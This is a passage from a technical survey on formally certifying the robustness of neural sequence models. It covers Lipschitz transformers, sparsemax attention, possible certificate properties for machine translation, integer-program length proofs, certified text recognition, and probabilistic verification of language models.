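On Tiny ImageNet, the attention and shift models are equally accurate, but the shift model's certified rate is twelve times as high. The convolutional network had the advantage of extra generated training images, though these raised the shift model's CIFAR-10 results by only about two points. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) also found that Lipschitz transformers did no better than comparable convolutional networks, and attributed this to the loose bounds of the attention substitutes.

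Shifts are easy to bound because they only rearrange numbers, which preserves distances exactly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used shifts to build certifiable image models with one to two billion parameters, and improved on earlier Lipschitz models' certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points. So certifiable design can scale, but a shift always moves information between the same positions, whereas the positions attention draws on depend on the content. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

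### A language model with a bound of 10

In the largest test on language, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. The transformers had no layer normalization and divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its inputs have size at most 1.

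They also changed the residual connections, which normally add each block's output to its input. Even if every block has a constant of 1, this addition can double the bound at every block, giving 4,096 after 12 blocks. They replaced it with a weighted average of input and output, which keeps the bound at 1. Finally, they limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
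|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |

The model with a limit of 16 also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. The bounds multiply from layer to layer when the limit exceeds 1, and a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful as a certificate.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it seems, because it applies to the root mean square of the change in output over the whole vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, one token's score could change by more than 2,000 times the size of the input change if the other scores stayed the same. Word vectors in this model have a size of up to 1, so a certificate that covers replacing a word would need a very large margin.

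The accurate model is probably much less sensitive than its bound suggests. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A transformer with two million parameters reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2 on the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text. It is therefore unclear how much of the accuracy loss on internet text is unavoidable. Brau and colleagues report that residual networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) extends this work to attention. These results show what a network can represent, but not whether a function that changes so slowly can predict the next token well.

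### Replacing the softmax

Exact verification needs a different change to attention. Sparsemax, which Liao and colleagues used in their lane departure system, subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. Two scores of 0.5 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.62 and 0.38 from a softmax. If the two scores differ by 1 or more, the lower one gets no weight.

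Replacing softmax with sparsemax barely changed accuracy. With layer normalization that omits the division, a one-layer model predicted the direction of lane departure correctly in 98.3% of cases with sparsemax and 98.0% with softmax. With two layers, the figures were 98.5% with sparsemax and 98.6% with softmax.

Network size limits the method. The networks had about 1,600 neurons, and only the last of ten time steps could change, yet encoding a one-layer model still took about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Liao and colleagues used two shortcuts to reduce the average solving time on five inputs from 39 minutes to under 4, but they call the method an interim solution.

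Their exact results also show that a more accurate architecture can be less robust. They trained five transformers and five networks of similar size without attention, and checked each on 20 inputs. The networks without attention withstood every perturbation of the tested size in all 100 cases, while the transformers did so in only 69.

### Should the model change to suit the verifier?

The case for verifiable architectures is that they already give useful certificates with almost no extra computation. A Lipschitz-bounded image classifier produces a certificate in a single run, whereas verifiers for standard transformers can take minutes to certify a tiny change to one word. Brau and colleagues describe a text method that bounds sensitivity to edits directly, so one run certifies robustness to a certain number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions.

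The opposing argument is that a certificate applies only to the network it was computed for. Proving that a specially built model is robust does not show that the pre-trained transformers people use are robust, and few would switch to a language model that predicts barely half as many tokens correctly. On this view, slow progress on certifying models like TinyBERT is worth more than strong certificates for specially built ones.

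Convolutional networks for image classification combine good accuracy with high certified rates, which is evidence for verifiable design. The second argument is stronger for language models, because no design with a useful bound has yet come close to the accuracy of ordinary models.

Even a model designed to be verifiable needs its proofs checked. A common method for computing a matrix's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in one certifier's code. The demonstration certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the test images.

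Tighter bounds don't always require changing the model. Replacing boxes with disks made bounds usable for unmodified networks. Xie and Alanwar describe it as an open question whether any set of fixed size can do the same for LSTMs and GRUs over sequences of unlimited length.

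## What would a certificate for a translation have to say?

Ko and colleagues limited POPQORN to classifiers because it is "not straightforward to define a mistake" in other tasks. A classifier makes a mistake when it outputs the wrong label, but a sentence usually has many correct translations. In German, "The film begins at eight" can become "Der Film beginnt um acht" or "Der Film fängt um acht an", and switching from one to the other is not a mistake. Researchers therefore have to decide what the bounds for a translation model should prove before computing them.

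### Candidate properties

Let S be the perturbation set around a source sentence x̄, and let T(x) be the model's translation of x. The original translation is y = T(x̄), with tokens y₁, …, yₘ, the last of which is a marker that ends the output. A certificate could guarantee any of these conditions for every x in S:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identical output | T(x) = y |
| Bounded length | T(x) has at most L tokens |
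| Absent token | T(x) does not contain the token k |
| Present token | T(x) contains the token k |
| Bounded quality loss | Q(T(x)) ≥ Q(y) − d, for some quality score Q |
| Same meaning | T(x) means the same as y |

Bounded length matters because some attacks try to make a model produce very long outputs. The token properties also correspond to attacks. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) defines a keyword attack, which succeeds if the output contains all of the attacker's chosen words. With one keyword, proving that the token is absent rules the attack out. The paper's second attack succeeds if the output differs from the original at every position, so a verifier must prove that at least one position always keeps its token to rule it out.

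A bound on quality or distance allows harmless rewording, but it can also allow serious errors. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a German sentence in which a policeman helps protesters. Replacing one word, "hilft" (helps), with "verhaftet" (arrests) makes him arrest them. Replacing "beginnt" with "fängt … an" changes more words but keeps the meaning, since both mean "begins".

Automatic scores are also imperfect measures of meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how similar sentence pairs were in meaning. For English pairs, the ratings correlated at 0.36 with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and at 0.50 with chrF, which counts shared character sequences. Newer scores such as COMET are neural networks, so a verifier would have to bound a second network. People want a translation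 to keep the same meaning, but "same meaning" has no formal definition that a verifier could use.

### One prefix is enough for identical output

With greedy decoding, the decoder picks the highest-scoring token at each step and uses it as input for the next. One changed token can therefore change every token after it, and the number of possible outputs is enormous. To certify that the translation stays the same, however, a verifier needs to consider only the original output.

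Write s(v | x, p) for the score of token v when the source is x and the decoder has already produced the prefix p. Suppose the verifier proves that

s(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − s(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) > 0

for every x in S, every step t from 1 to m and every rival token v. Then T(x) = y for every x in S, by induction:

- At the first step, the prefix is empty whatever the source is. The margins are positive, so the decoder picks y₁.
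- If the decoder has produced y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ so far, its prefix is the original one. The margins for step t therefore apply, and it picks yₜ.
- At step m it picks the end marker and stops.

Conversely, if the output is the same for every x in S, none of these margins can be negative, so the two conditions differ only when there are ties. The reduction therefore loses no precision, and a translation becomes m classification problems that share a source sentence. Michel and colleagues' attack uses the same idea, and each step aims to make a wrong token more likely, assuming that all the earlier tokens are right.

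Fixing the prefix also makes a transformer decoder easier to bound. The earlier output tokens' vectors are constant, so the first self-attention layer needs no relaxation. The source enters through cross-attention, where the decoder's queries attend to the encoder's keys and values. In the first decoder layer these queries are also constant, so the scores are linear in the keys. From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values all vary with the source.

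The vocabulary is the main source of computation. With 25 output tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the verifier has to prove 25 × 31,999, or about 800,000, margins, compared with one for a two-class sentiment model. Some translation models have vocabularies twice as large. The margins share most of the computation because they use the same ranges inside the network, but each needs its own final backward pass. Bounding a decoder layer of width 512 over 25 positions takes 12,800 backward passes, one per neuron, so the margins take about as many as 62 such layers. Interval bounds, which take little computation, could avoid some of these passes by ruling out tokens that score far below the winning token.

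Making every step succeed is probably harder. The certified radius of a 25-token translation is the smallest of the radii for its 25 steps. If the verifier succeeded at each step 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, it would certify 78% of such translations. At 95% per step, it would certify only 28%. The margin is likely to be small wherever two wordings are almost equally good, as with "beginnt" and "fängt", so a proof can fail because of a choice that makes no difference to the reader.

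### Once the output may change

Suppose the aim is only to prove that the output never exceeds 50 tokens. Analysing the original prefix is no longer enough, because a changed output may still be within the limit. If "fängt" can score highest at the third step for some x in S, the verifier has to analyse what follows both "Der Film fängt" and "Der Film beginnt", because the margins for one prefix don't apply to the other.

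If two tokens can win at each of 25 steps, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible outputs. If only three steps on any path are uncertain, there are at most eight, which is manageable. Because "fängt" wins only on part of S, the verifier can also get tighter bounds by restricting its analysis of that branch to that part.

A verifier could instead merge the branches into a box around the vectors of all the tokens that the decoder might choose, as ARC does with the states of an LSTM, but this would loosen the bounds at every later step. An integer program can represent the choice of tokens exactly, but the solver then has to search through the branches.

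A few weak properties can be certified without branching. If a name is the third token of the original translation, certifying the first three tokens proves that the name is always present. Cheng and colleagues' attack on every position succeeds only if every token changes, so certifying the first token rules it out. This takes about 32,000 margins but proves very little, because a translation can still begin with "Der" and go wrong afterwards.

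Proving that a token is absent is much harder. Unless the whole output stays the same, the verifier must show that the token is not chosen at any step of any output that S can produce. To certify a quality score, the verifier needs all these outputs and a bound on the score of each.

### Beam search and sampling

Many translation systems use beam search instead of greedy decoding. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step, often five, and ranks them by total probability. The original translation may then contain tokens that were not the top choice at their step, so positive margins are neither necessary nor sufficient for the translation to stay the same.

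One way to prove identical output is to show that the decoder keeps the same five partial translations at every step and ranks the same one first at the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the five have 160,000 possible continuations. Each of the five continuations it keeps must score higher than the other 159,995, so a single step requires about 800,000 comparisons, as many as greedy decoding needs for the entire sentence.

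The comparisons are also harder. A token's log-probability is its score minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. This sum cancels when two tokens follow the same prefix, but not when they follow different ones, so the verifier has to bound it. Such a proof would often fail even when the final translation stays the same, because the fifth and sixth candidates can be almost tied without affecting it.

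Very confident translations are an exception. If the verifier proves that the probability of y stays above one half throughout S, then every beginning of y also has a probability above one half, and no other partial translation of the same length can be more probable. Beam search of any width therefore returns y, provided it ranks candidates by total probability and doesn't stop early. This proof needs only the original prefix, but for 25 tokens it requires an average probability of about 97% per token.

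With sampling, the model draws each token at random, so even the unperturbed sentence has no single translation. A standard way to sample is to add a random number from a certain distribution to each score and choose the token with the highest total. If these random numbers are fixed in advance, they are constants in the margins and the induction works as before, but the certificate covers only that one draw.

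A more useful guarantee for sampling would be a lower bound on the probability of the original translation. This probability is the product of p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over all steps, so again only the original prefix matters. But the bound falls quickly with length. If every token has a certified probability of at least 90%, the bound for a 25-token translation is only 7%.

### Sometimes the translation should change

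Even with exact bounds and unlimited computing time, a verifier could not prove that a translation stays the same when it doesn't, and many changes to the source should change the translation. Gupta, He and colleagues treated identical output as a sign of error in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (2020). They replaced or removed words in 200 English sentences to change the meaning, translated the original and altered sentences into Hindi and Chinese, and looked for pairs with the same translation. They found 308 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 223 in Bing Microsoft Translator.

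In one pair, the American South has either "emerged" or "died" as a hub of car manufacturing. The system gave both sentences the same Chinese translation, in which the South has become a hub. If a perturbation set contained both sentences, a certificate that the output is the same for every sentence in the set would prove that the system makes this mistake.

Gupta and colleagues also recount how the Norwegian team's cooks at the 2018 Winter Olympics tried to order 1,500 eggs in Korean, and Google Translate changed the number to 15,000. The useful guarantee here would be that the translation always contains the correct number, whatever else changes.

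Their opposite rule isn't reliable either. Without an optional filter, only about 57% of the pairs they flagged contained an error. One likely reason is that some replacements hardly change the meaning, as when "affirmed" replaces "confirmed".

*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, by Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), describes similar output as sufficient but not necessary for robustness, since a good translation can take many forms. Similar output is sufficient only if the perturbation preserves the meaning of the source. For typos and changes of letter case, Niu and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between the similarity of the outputs and the share of translation quality retained, so similar output is a good proxy for quality under that kind of noise.

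For some edits, we can say exactly how the translation should change. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) made 10,000 small edits to German and English sentences. They changed a number or a person's gender, or added or removed a common word such as an adverb, and expected only the matching part of the translation to change. But 18% of the translations from a recurrent model and 13% of those from a transformer changed substantially. In one sentence about a bus accident, changing the number of elderly passengers from 43 to 45 produced "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

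The fixed-prefix proof also works for this kind of property. The verifier divides S into groups of sentences that should have the same translation and uses that translation as the group's prefix. But someone has to supply the expected translations, which is difficult even for small edits. Removing an adverb from the start of a German sentence changes the word order, and changing "one" to "two" affects the noun and often the verb.

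Software testers have proposed looser rules. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, by He, Meister and Su (2019), uses the rule that similar source sentences should have translations with similar grammatical structures. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) requires the translations of a phrase in two contexts to lie within a distance d that the developer chooses. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) lists further rules, such as translating the same input words similarly.

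Rules that compare the structures of translations are useful for testing because a person can dismiss a false alarm. They are less suitable for proofs. Pinjia He and colleagues say only that similar sentences should "typically" have translations with similar structures, and correct translations can break this rule. For example, German can translate "begins" as "beginnt" or "fängt … an", which differ in structure. A verifier would also need a formal model of the parser used to compare the structures.

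### How much do translations change in practice?

Early attacks changed translations easily but often changed the source's meaning too. Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German LSTM with attention, using 500 image captions of about 11.5 words. They changed the output at every position for 89.4% of the captions, replacing 3.5 words on average. They also got one chosen keyword into the output every time, with an average of 1.8 replacements. They left out attacks that only need to change some part of the output, because these were trivial.

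In one example, they wanted the German for "dog sits" in the output, so they changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". A translation of the new sentence should mention a dog, so this success is poor evidence of a fault in the model.

Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it damages the translation more than the source. They replaced three words per sentence and measured both kinds of damage with chrF. For a French-to-English LSTM, unrestricted replacements lowered the source's similarity to the original by 26% and the translation's quality by 26%. Swapping letters within words lowered source similarity by 13% and translation quality by 24%, which is clearer evidence of a fault in the model.

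Typos are a more sensible perturbation set for requiring identical output, because they usually don't change the intended meaning. Older models handled them badly. In an example from Niu and colleagues, one wrong letter in a Finnish sentence changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably."

Newer models translate misspelled text much better. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares small OPUS models, each trained for a single language pair, with larger multilingual ones. The table shows the English-to-German results. The first two columns use COMET on edited text with artificial typos. The last two compare translations of original social media posts with translations of the same posts after people corrected the spelling, and an overlap of 100 means identical wording.

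| Model | Quality on clean text | Points lost if every word has two letters swapped | Overlap with translation of corrected post | Quality lost through uncorrected spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | 22.5 | 86.1 | 2.73 |
| Tower | 88.2 | 19.4 | 87.3 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 3.9 | 87.1 | 1.15 |

GPT-3.5 loses less than a fifth as much quality as OPUS on the social media posts, but its wording changes almost as much. So the newer models come much closer to bounded quality loss than to identical output. Unfortunately, identical output is the property with the simple proof. The models in this comparison are several generations old, and current ones are probably more robust.

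Smaller recent models still lose some quality when the input contains typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated typos based on each language's keyboard layout. When they raised the typo rate from 10% to 70%, the translation score of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 35.4 to 29.7. Across the Gemma models, translation out of English was more robust than translation into it.

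Typos are also an awkward perturbation set for a verifier, because they change how the model splits words into tokens. When Peters and Martins put a typo in every English word, the average number of OPUS tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71. The input then has a different length, which causes the same problem as an inserted word.

Robustness to typos doesn't imply robustness to rewording. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they are harder to translate. The average COMET score of an OPUS model and NLLB fell from 0.63 on the original texts to 0.48 on the rewrites, but was 0.64 on rewrites from the same language model without this training. The trained model's rewrites had fewer grammatical errors than the originals.

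Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because the rewrites tend to use idioms such as "dead set", which are harder for any translator. The method also preserves meaning only loosely, because the training reward is the same for all rewrites above a fairly low similarity threshold. A certificate against such rewrites would first need a precise list of the texts that count as having the same meaning.

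## Which models with sequence outputs have been certified by computing bounds?

Researchers have computed certified bounds for two kinds of models that output sequences, both with image inputs. Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, proved limits on output length for a small model that lists handwritten digits. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, proved that models that read words in photographs keep giving the same text. No translation model appears to have such a certificate.

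### Greedy decoding as an integer program

Wang and colleagues wanted to prove that a model always stops within K steps under greedy decoding, for every input in the perturbation set. An attacker who can trigger very long outputs could tie up an online service, and other software may rely on outputs of limited length. (A service can also cut its outputs off after K tokens, so the proof mainly shows that the model stops by itself.)

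This property allows the output to change, so the verifier can't analyse only the original prefix. Wang and colleagues cover all possible outputs with one mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A standard solver searches for an input that satisfies the constraints and makes the output too long. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the limit holds.

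Their digit model has a convolutional encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a plain recurrent decoder with ReLU in place of tanh. The first constraints keep every pixel within δ of its original value. Linear layers become equations. For a ReLU with input a, output r and a range from l < 0 to u > 0, the program adds a binary variable d and four constraints:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ a − l(1 − d)

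If d = 1, these force r = a, and if d = 0, they force r = 0.

The new part is the choice of token. Let s(v) be the score of token v, with a lower limit l(v), and let U be the largest upper limit on any token's score. The program adds a variable m for the highest score and a binary variable d(v) for every token:

m ≥ s(v) and m ≤ s(v) + (U − l(v))(1 − d(v)) for every v, with Σ d(v) = 1

For the one token with d(v) = 1, the second constraint becomes m ≤ s(v), so this token must have the highest score. For every other token, the added U − l(v) is large enough that the constraint has no effect.

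The decoder's next input is then Σ d(v)e(v), where e(v) is the vector of token v. Only one d(v) is 1, so the sum equals the chosen token's vector. The sum is also linear in the variables, so the program can pass it to the next decoder step and repeat the construction K times.

Finally, the solver considers how far the highest-scoring other token leads the end marker at each of these K steps, and maximises the smallest of these leads over all inputs in the set. If the maximum is positive, the solver has found an input for which the decoder is still running after K steps. If it is negative, the decoder chooses the end marker within K steps for every input in the set.

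The solver begins its search through the possible outputs by letting the binary variables take fractional values. How much this helps depends on the interval bounds that supply l and U. Suppose two tokens score 2 and 5, so the second should be chosen. If U − l(v) is 6, the constraints still allow d = 0.5 for the first token, which makes the next input an equal mixture of two token vectors. If U − l(v) is 60, they allow d = 0.95. The solver must branch to rule out such mixtures, and there are more of them at later steps because the intervals widen at each step.

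### What the length proofs cover

The digit model takes a canvas with one to three MNIST digits and lists them from left to right. The model has a decoder with 32 hidden units and is 91.2% accurate. For each image, Wang and colleagues gave the solver 30 minutes to prove that no allowed perturbation makes the output longer than the correct list.

The solver succeeded at small perturbations but ran out of time on a large share of images at larger ones. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1. Attacks on 100 images did not lengthen any output when pixels changed by up to 0.01, or about 1.3 of the 255 grey levels. At 0.1, an attack changed the output for one image from "6 1" to "6 1 1".

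Wang and colleagues built the verifier because their attack on Show-and-Tell, a captioning model for ordinary photographs, had been inconclusive. They had changed pixels by up to 0.5 in 500 images, and only one caption grew beyond 20 words, the longest length in the training data. Either the model was robust or the attack was too weak, and a proof could have settled which. But they ran the verifier only on the digit model, so the question remains open. Show-and-Tell also has an LSTM decoder, which such a program can't represent exactly.

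### The translation model they attacked

Wang and colleagues also attacked a German-to-English translation model but did not try to verify it. The model uses attention and four-layer LSTMs with 1,024 units, and by a rough count it has more than 100 million weights.

Output length is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. The attack instead tries to lower the end marker's lead at every step of the current output, by minimising

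Σₜ max(sₜ(end) − highest other score at step t, −ε).

The limit −ε stops the attack from optimizing steps where the end marker already scores clearly below another token. Words are discrete, so the attack can't change them by following a gradient. It instead adjusts a probability for each possible word at each position, then samples words from those probabilities.

The 100 test sentences had translations of at most 75 tokens. When Wang and colleagues replaced every word at random, only 3 of a million translations exceeded 100 tokens, compared with about 10% under the gradient attack. In the most extreme case, a three-token input, "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat", produced 575 tokens, nearly all of them "ICEcat".

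When the attack could move the word vectors anywhere, without having to match real words, every attempt produced more than 500 tokens. A 500-token limit on output length therefore doesn't hold for that perturbation set, and no verifier could prove it. Verifiers that enclose a word's substitutes in a ball or box may face the same problem, because they also cover the points between words, where the model may behave much worse than on any real sentence. A small region around a few synonyms could still be safe, but the attacks didn't cover that case.

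The integer program would also be very large. If the output vocabulary is as large as the input vocabulary, choosing the tokens takes about 36,548 binary variables per step, or 1.8 million for 50 steps, compared with about 11 per step for the digit model.

### Reading words in photographs

Shao and colleagues certify that the output stays exactly the same. This requirement suits their task, reading text in photographs, much better than it suits translation, because a word on a street sign normally has one correct reading, which slight noise in the photograph shouldn't change.

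They tested three designs, each of which receives a grey image of 20 by 100 pixels:

- The CTC model straightens the image, extracts features with a convolutional network and passes them through an LSTM. It then assigns a label to each frame, roughly a vertical slice of the image.
- The attention decoder starts in the same way but adds a second LSTM, which outputs one character at a time. At each step it receives an attention-weighted average of the features and the previous character.
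- The vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, processes them in five attention layers of width 128 and predicts all the characters in parallel.

The first two have about 500,000 weights each and the transformer has about 700,000. The attention decoder most resembles a translation model because it feeds its output characters back in as input. A verifier can hold these characters at their original values by the fixed-prefix induction.

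Shao and colleagues use linear bound propagation throughout. They take the bounding planes for the LSTMs from Prover. For the softmax, they start with the curved bounds from Wei and colleagues and replace them with tangent planes. Their layer normalization omits the division by the standard deviation, as in most earlier work on transformers.

The straightening step needed new bounds. A small network predicts where to sample the original image, and each new pixel is a weighted average of original pixels. Each weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor, each given by max(0, 1 − |p|), where p is the distance from the original pixel to the sampling point along that axis. A perturbation changes both the pixel values and the sampling points, so the verifier has to bound products of a pixel value and two factors that all vary.

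The verifier first encloses the tent-shaped graph of each factor between two lines. If p ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the lower line is flat at 0.5, and the upper line can be any line through the peak with a slope between −1 and 1. The verifier then bounds the products with the usual planes.

### Making the attention weights sum to one

DeepT had already constrained attention weights to sum to one when using zonotopes, and Shao and colleagues found a simple way to do the same for linear bounds. They take the weight with the widest interval and replace it with one minus the sum of the others. The new expression is linear, so the verifier can substitute it backwards without further relaxation. However, the replaced weight loses its own interval.

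This gives the exact range in the earlier example with two tokens. With more tokens, the result depends on which weight the verifier replaces. For example, if three tokens have values 1, 2 and 4 and scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576.

| How the verifier treats the weights | Range of the output |
|---|---|
| Unrelated intervals | [1.09, 4.03] |
| First weight replaced | [1.62, 3.30] |
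| Second weight replaced | [1.73, 3.00] |
| Third weight replaced | [1.12, 3.22] |
| Exact, with independent scores | [1.85, 2.94] |

All three intervals are equally wide, so Shao and colleagues' rule doesn't distinguish between the weights, although replacing the second is clearly best. A rule that also used the values would do better. Replacing a weight can even loosen a bound. If the values were 0, 0 and 1, replacing the third weight would give a range from −0.15 to 0.69, which is wider than that weight's own interval of 0.155 to 0.576. Shao and colleagues say they never saw the method do harm in practice, and it raised the certified rates of both the attention decoder and the transformer on every dataset.

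### When different labels spell the same word

In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model labels each frame with a character or a blank. The decoder merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks, so "-ff-l-yy--" becomes "fly". Many label sequences spell the same word, so requiring every label to stay the same would be too strict.

For each frame, the verifier lists the labels it can't rule out. If any frame has more than three, it stops without certifying the image. Otherwise it decodes every combination of the remaining labels and certifies the image if they all decode to the original word.

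Giving up when a frame has four possible labels doesn't miss any proofs, because at most three labels in one frame can leave the word unchanged if the other frames keep theirs. For example, if the frames are "f", "f", "y", the middle one could be "f", "y" or a blank and the word would still be "fy", but any other label would change it.

In the worst case, a model with 21 frames leaves 3²¹, or about 10 billion, combinations. Shao and colleagues report that the verifier usually either stops early without a result or has only about two dozen combinations to check. The LSTM's bounds loosen from frame to frame, so the number of possible labels tends to jump near the end.

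This is a small example of certifying a weaker property than identical raw output. It works because a short rule determines which outputs mean the same thing, whereas translation has no such short rule.

### How many images they certified

Shao and colleagues trained the models on adversarial examples and tested them on six datasets of word images. For each dataset, they took the first 200 images that a model recognized correctly and let every pixel change by up to ε. The table shows the share of these images they certified.

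| Dataset | CTC, ε = 0.003 | Attention decoder, ε = 0.003 | Transformer, ε = 0.003 | CTC, ε = 0.005 | Attention decoder, ε = 0.005 | Transformer, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 76.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 48.5% | 39.0% | 57.5% |
| IC13 | 89.5% | 82.0% | 87.0% | 59.0% | 52.0% | 74.5% |
| IC15 | 56.5% | 35.0% | 58.5% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 41.0% |
| SVT | 68.0% | 42.5% | 65.5% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 58.5% |
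| SVTP | 62.5% | 58.0% | 61.5% | 36.5% | 21.5% | 43.0% |
| CUTE | 83.0% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 41.0% | 33.0% | 58.0% |
| Average | 72.7% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 39.5% | 29.3% | 55.4% |

These percentages are useful, but the perturbations are small. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels. At a perturbation of 0.01, the transformer's average falls to 25.8%.

The CTC model does about as well as the transformer at 0.003 and falls behind only at 0.005. Shao and colleagues attribute its steeper drop to the products inside the LSTM and the number of unrolled steps.

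The attention decoder has the lowest rate on every dataset at both sizes. It is also the slowest to verify, at an average of 92 seconds per image, compared with 49 for the CTC model and 14 for the transformer.

The certified rates of both LSTM-based models also drop sharply for words of more than 9 characters, and the attention decoder is hard to certify on words of 11 or more. The transformer's rate falls less. Each extra character adds an LSTM step to the attention decoder, so the bounds loosen further. That can't fully explain the drop for the CTC model, whose LSTM processes the same number of frames for every word. Longer words also contain more characters that any model could get wrong, and one uncertain character can make the proof fail.

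Even the transformer becomes harder to certify as layers are added. Its average certified rate at 0.005 is 56.2% with four layers, 55.4% with five and 43.3% with six. Shao and colleagues call it infeasible to certify the two LSTM-based designs if the LSTM that processes the image features has more than one layer, though practical systems often use several bidirectional layers. The pre-trained version of the transformer was also too large for the study.

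The certified rate rises to nearly 100% if we count only the images on which the model is very confident. This is discouraging for translation, where confidence stays low because several good wordings get nearly equal scores.

The method could not certify any image against rotation in a reasonable time, and Shao and colleagues estimate that dividing the angles more finely could take weeks per image. Rotation moves many pixels by large amounts, so a box around all the rotated versions contains mostly images that no rotation produces.

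### How far this is from translation

The attention decoder has the basic structure of an older translation model, with an encoder, attention and an LSTM that outputs one token at a time. Its certificates show that linear bounds can be propagated through all of these parts. However, its task is easier than translation in several ways.

Its inputs are images, so a small continuous change is a realistic perturbation, which it isn't for words.

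The outputs are also much simpler than translations. The text readers have 42 classes and 11 to 21 output frames, so the verifier has to prove at most 861 margins per image, compared with about 800,000 for the earlier example of a 25-token translation. That translation also needs over twice as many decoder steps as an 11-character word, and words of that length are already difficult for the attention decoder.

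The transformer's better results don't carry over directly to translation either, because it predicts its characters in parallel, while a standard translation transformer generates tokens in order. Even with a fixed prefix, the verifier would have to bound a decoder as well as the encoder.

### Since 2024

No later deterministic certificate against input changes seems to exist for captioning, speech-to-text, summarization or translation. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) provides statistical certificates for speech recognition, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides them for models that combine images and text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text against changes to the training data rather than the input.

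The field's main competition has a similar gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks, none of them for translation, captioning or text generation. The one language task uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, and the vision transformers that classify images have 68,000 to 76,000. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, but it varies only five input numbers and checks a property of a single output number.

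Another benchmark comes from a database index in which one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle such a switch badly, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to replace the whole set. A translation decoder that uses greedy decoding makes a comparable choice after every token.

Deterministic guarantees exist for text generators when the input is fixed. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a sampled response to one prompt has a certain property. Its verifier runs the language model normally and builds a tree of possible responses, always expanding the most probable unfinished one. For example, if responses with a total probability of 60% have the property, responses totaling 25% lack it, and the remaining 15% is unexplored, the true probability lies between 60% and 75%.

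Because this method doesn't bound the network's arithmetic, it works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It takes about two minutes per prompt for responses of up to 32 tokens. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the smallest model's probability of a non-toxic response was between 68% and 91% on average. Wadhwa and colleagues note that the tree grows too quickly for the method to handle much longer responses.

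In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) use a similar tree for a small transformer that plans manufacturing steps. The model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible inputs, so they can analyse inputs one at a time. One version was 100% accurate on its test set under greedy decoding but still gave over 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects.

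Either method could cover a short list of perturbed sentences for translation by analysing each one separately. This approach can't cover a continuous region or the extremely long lists that arise when many words may change at once.

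## Can guarantees that do not bound the network's arithmetic reach translation?

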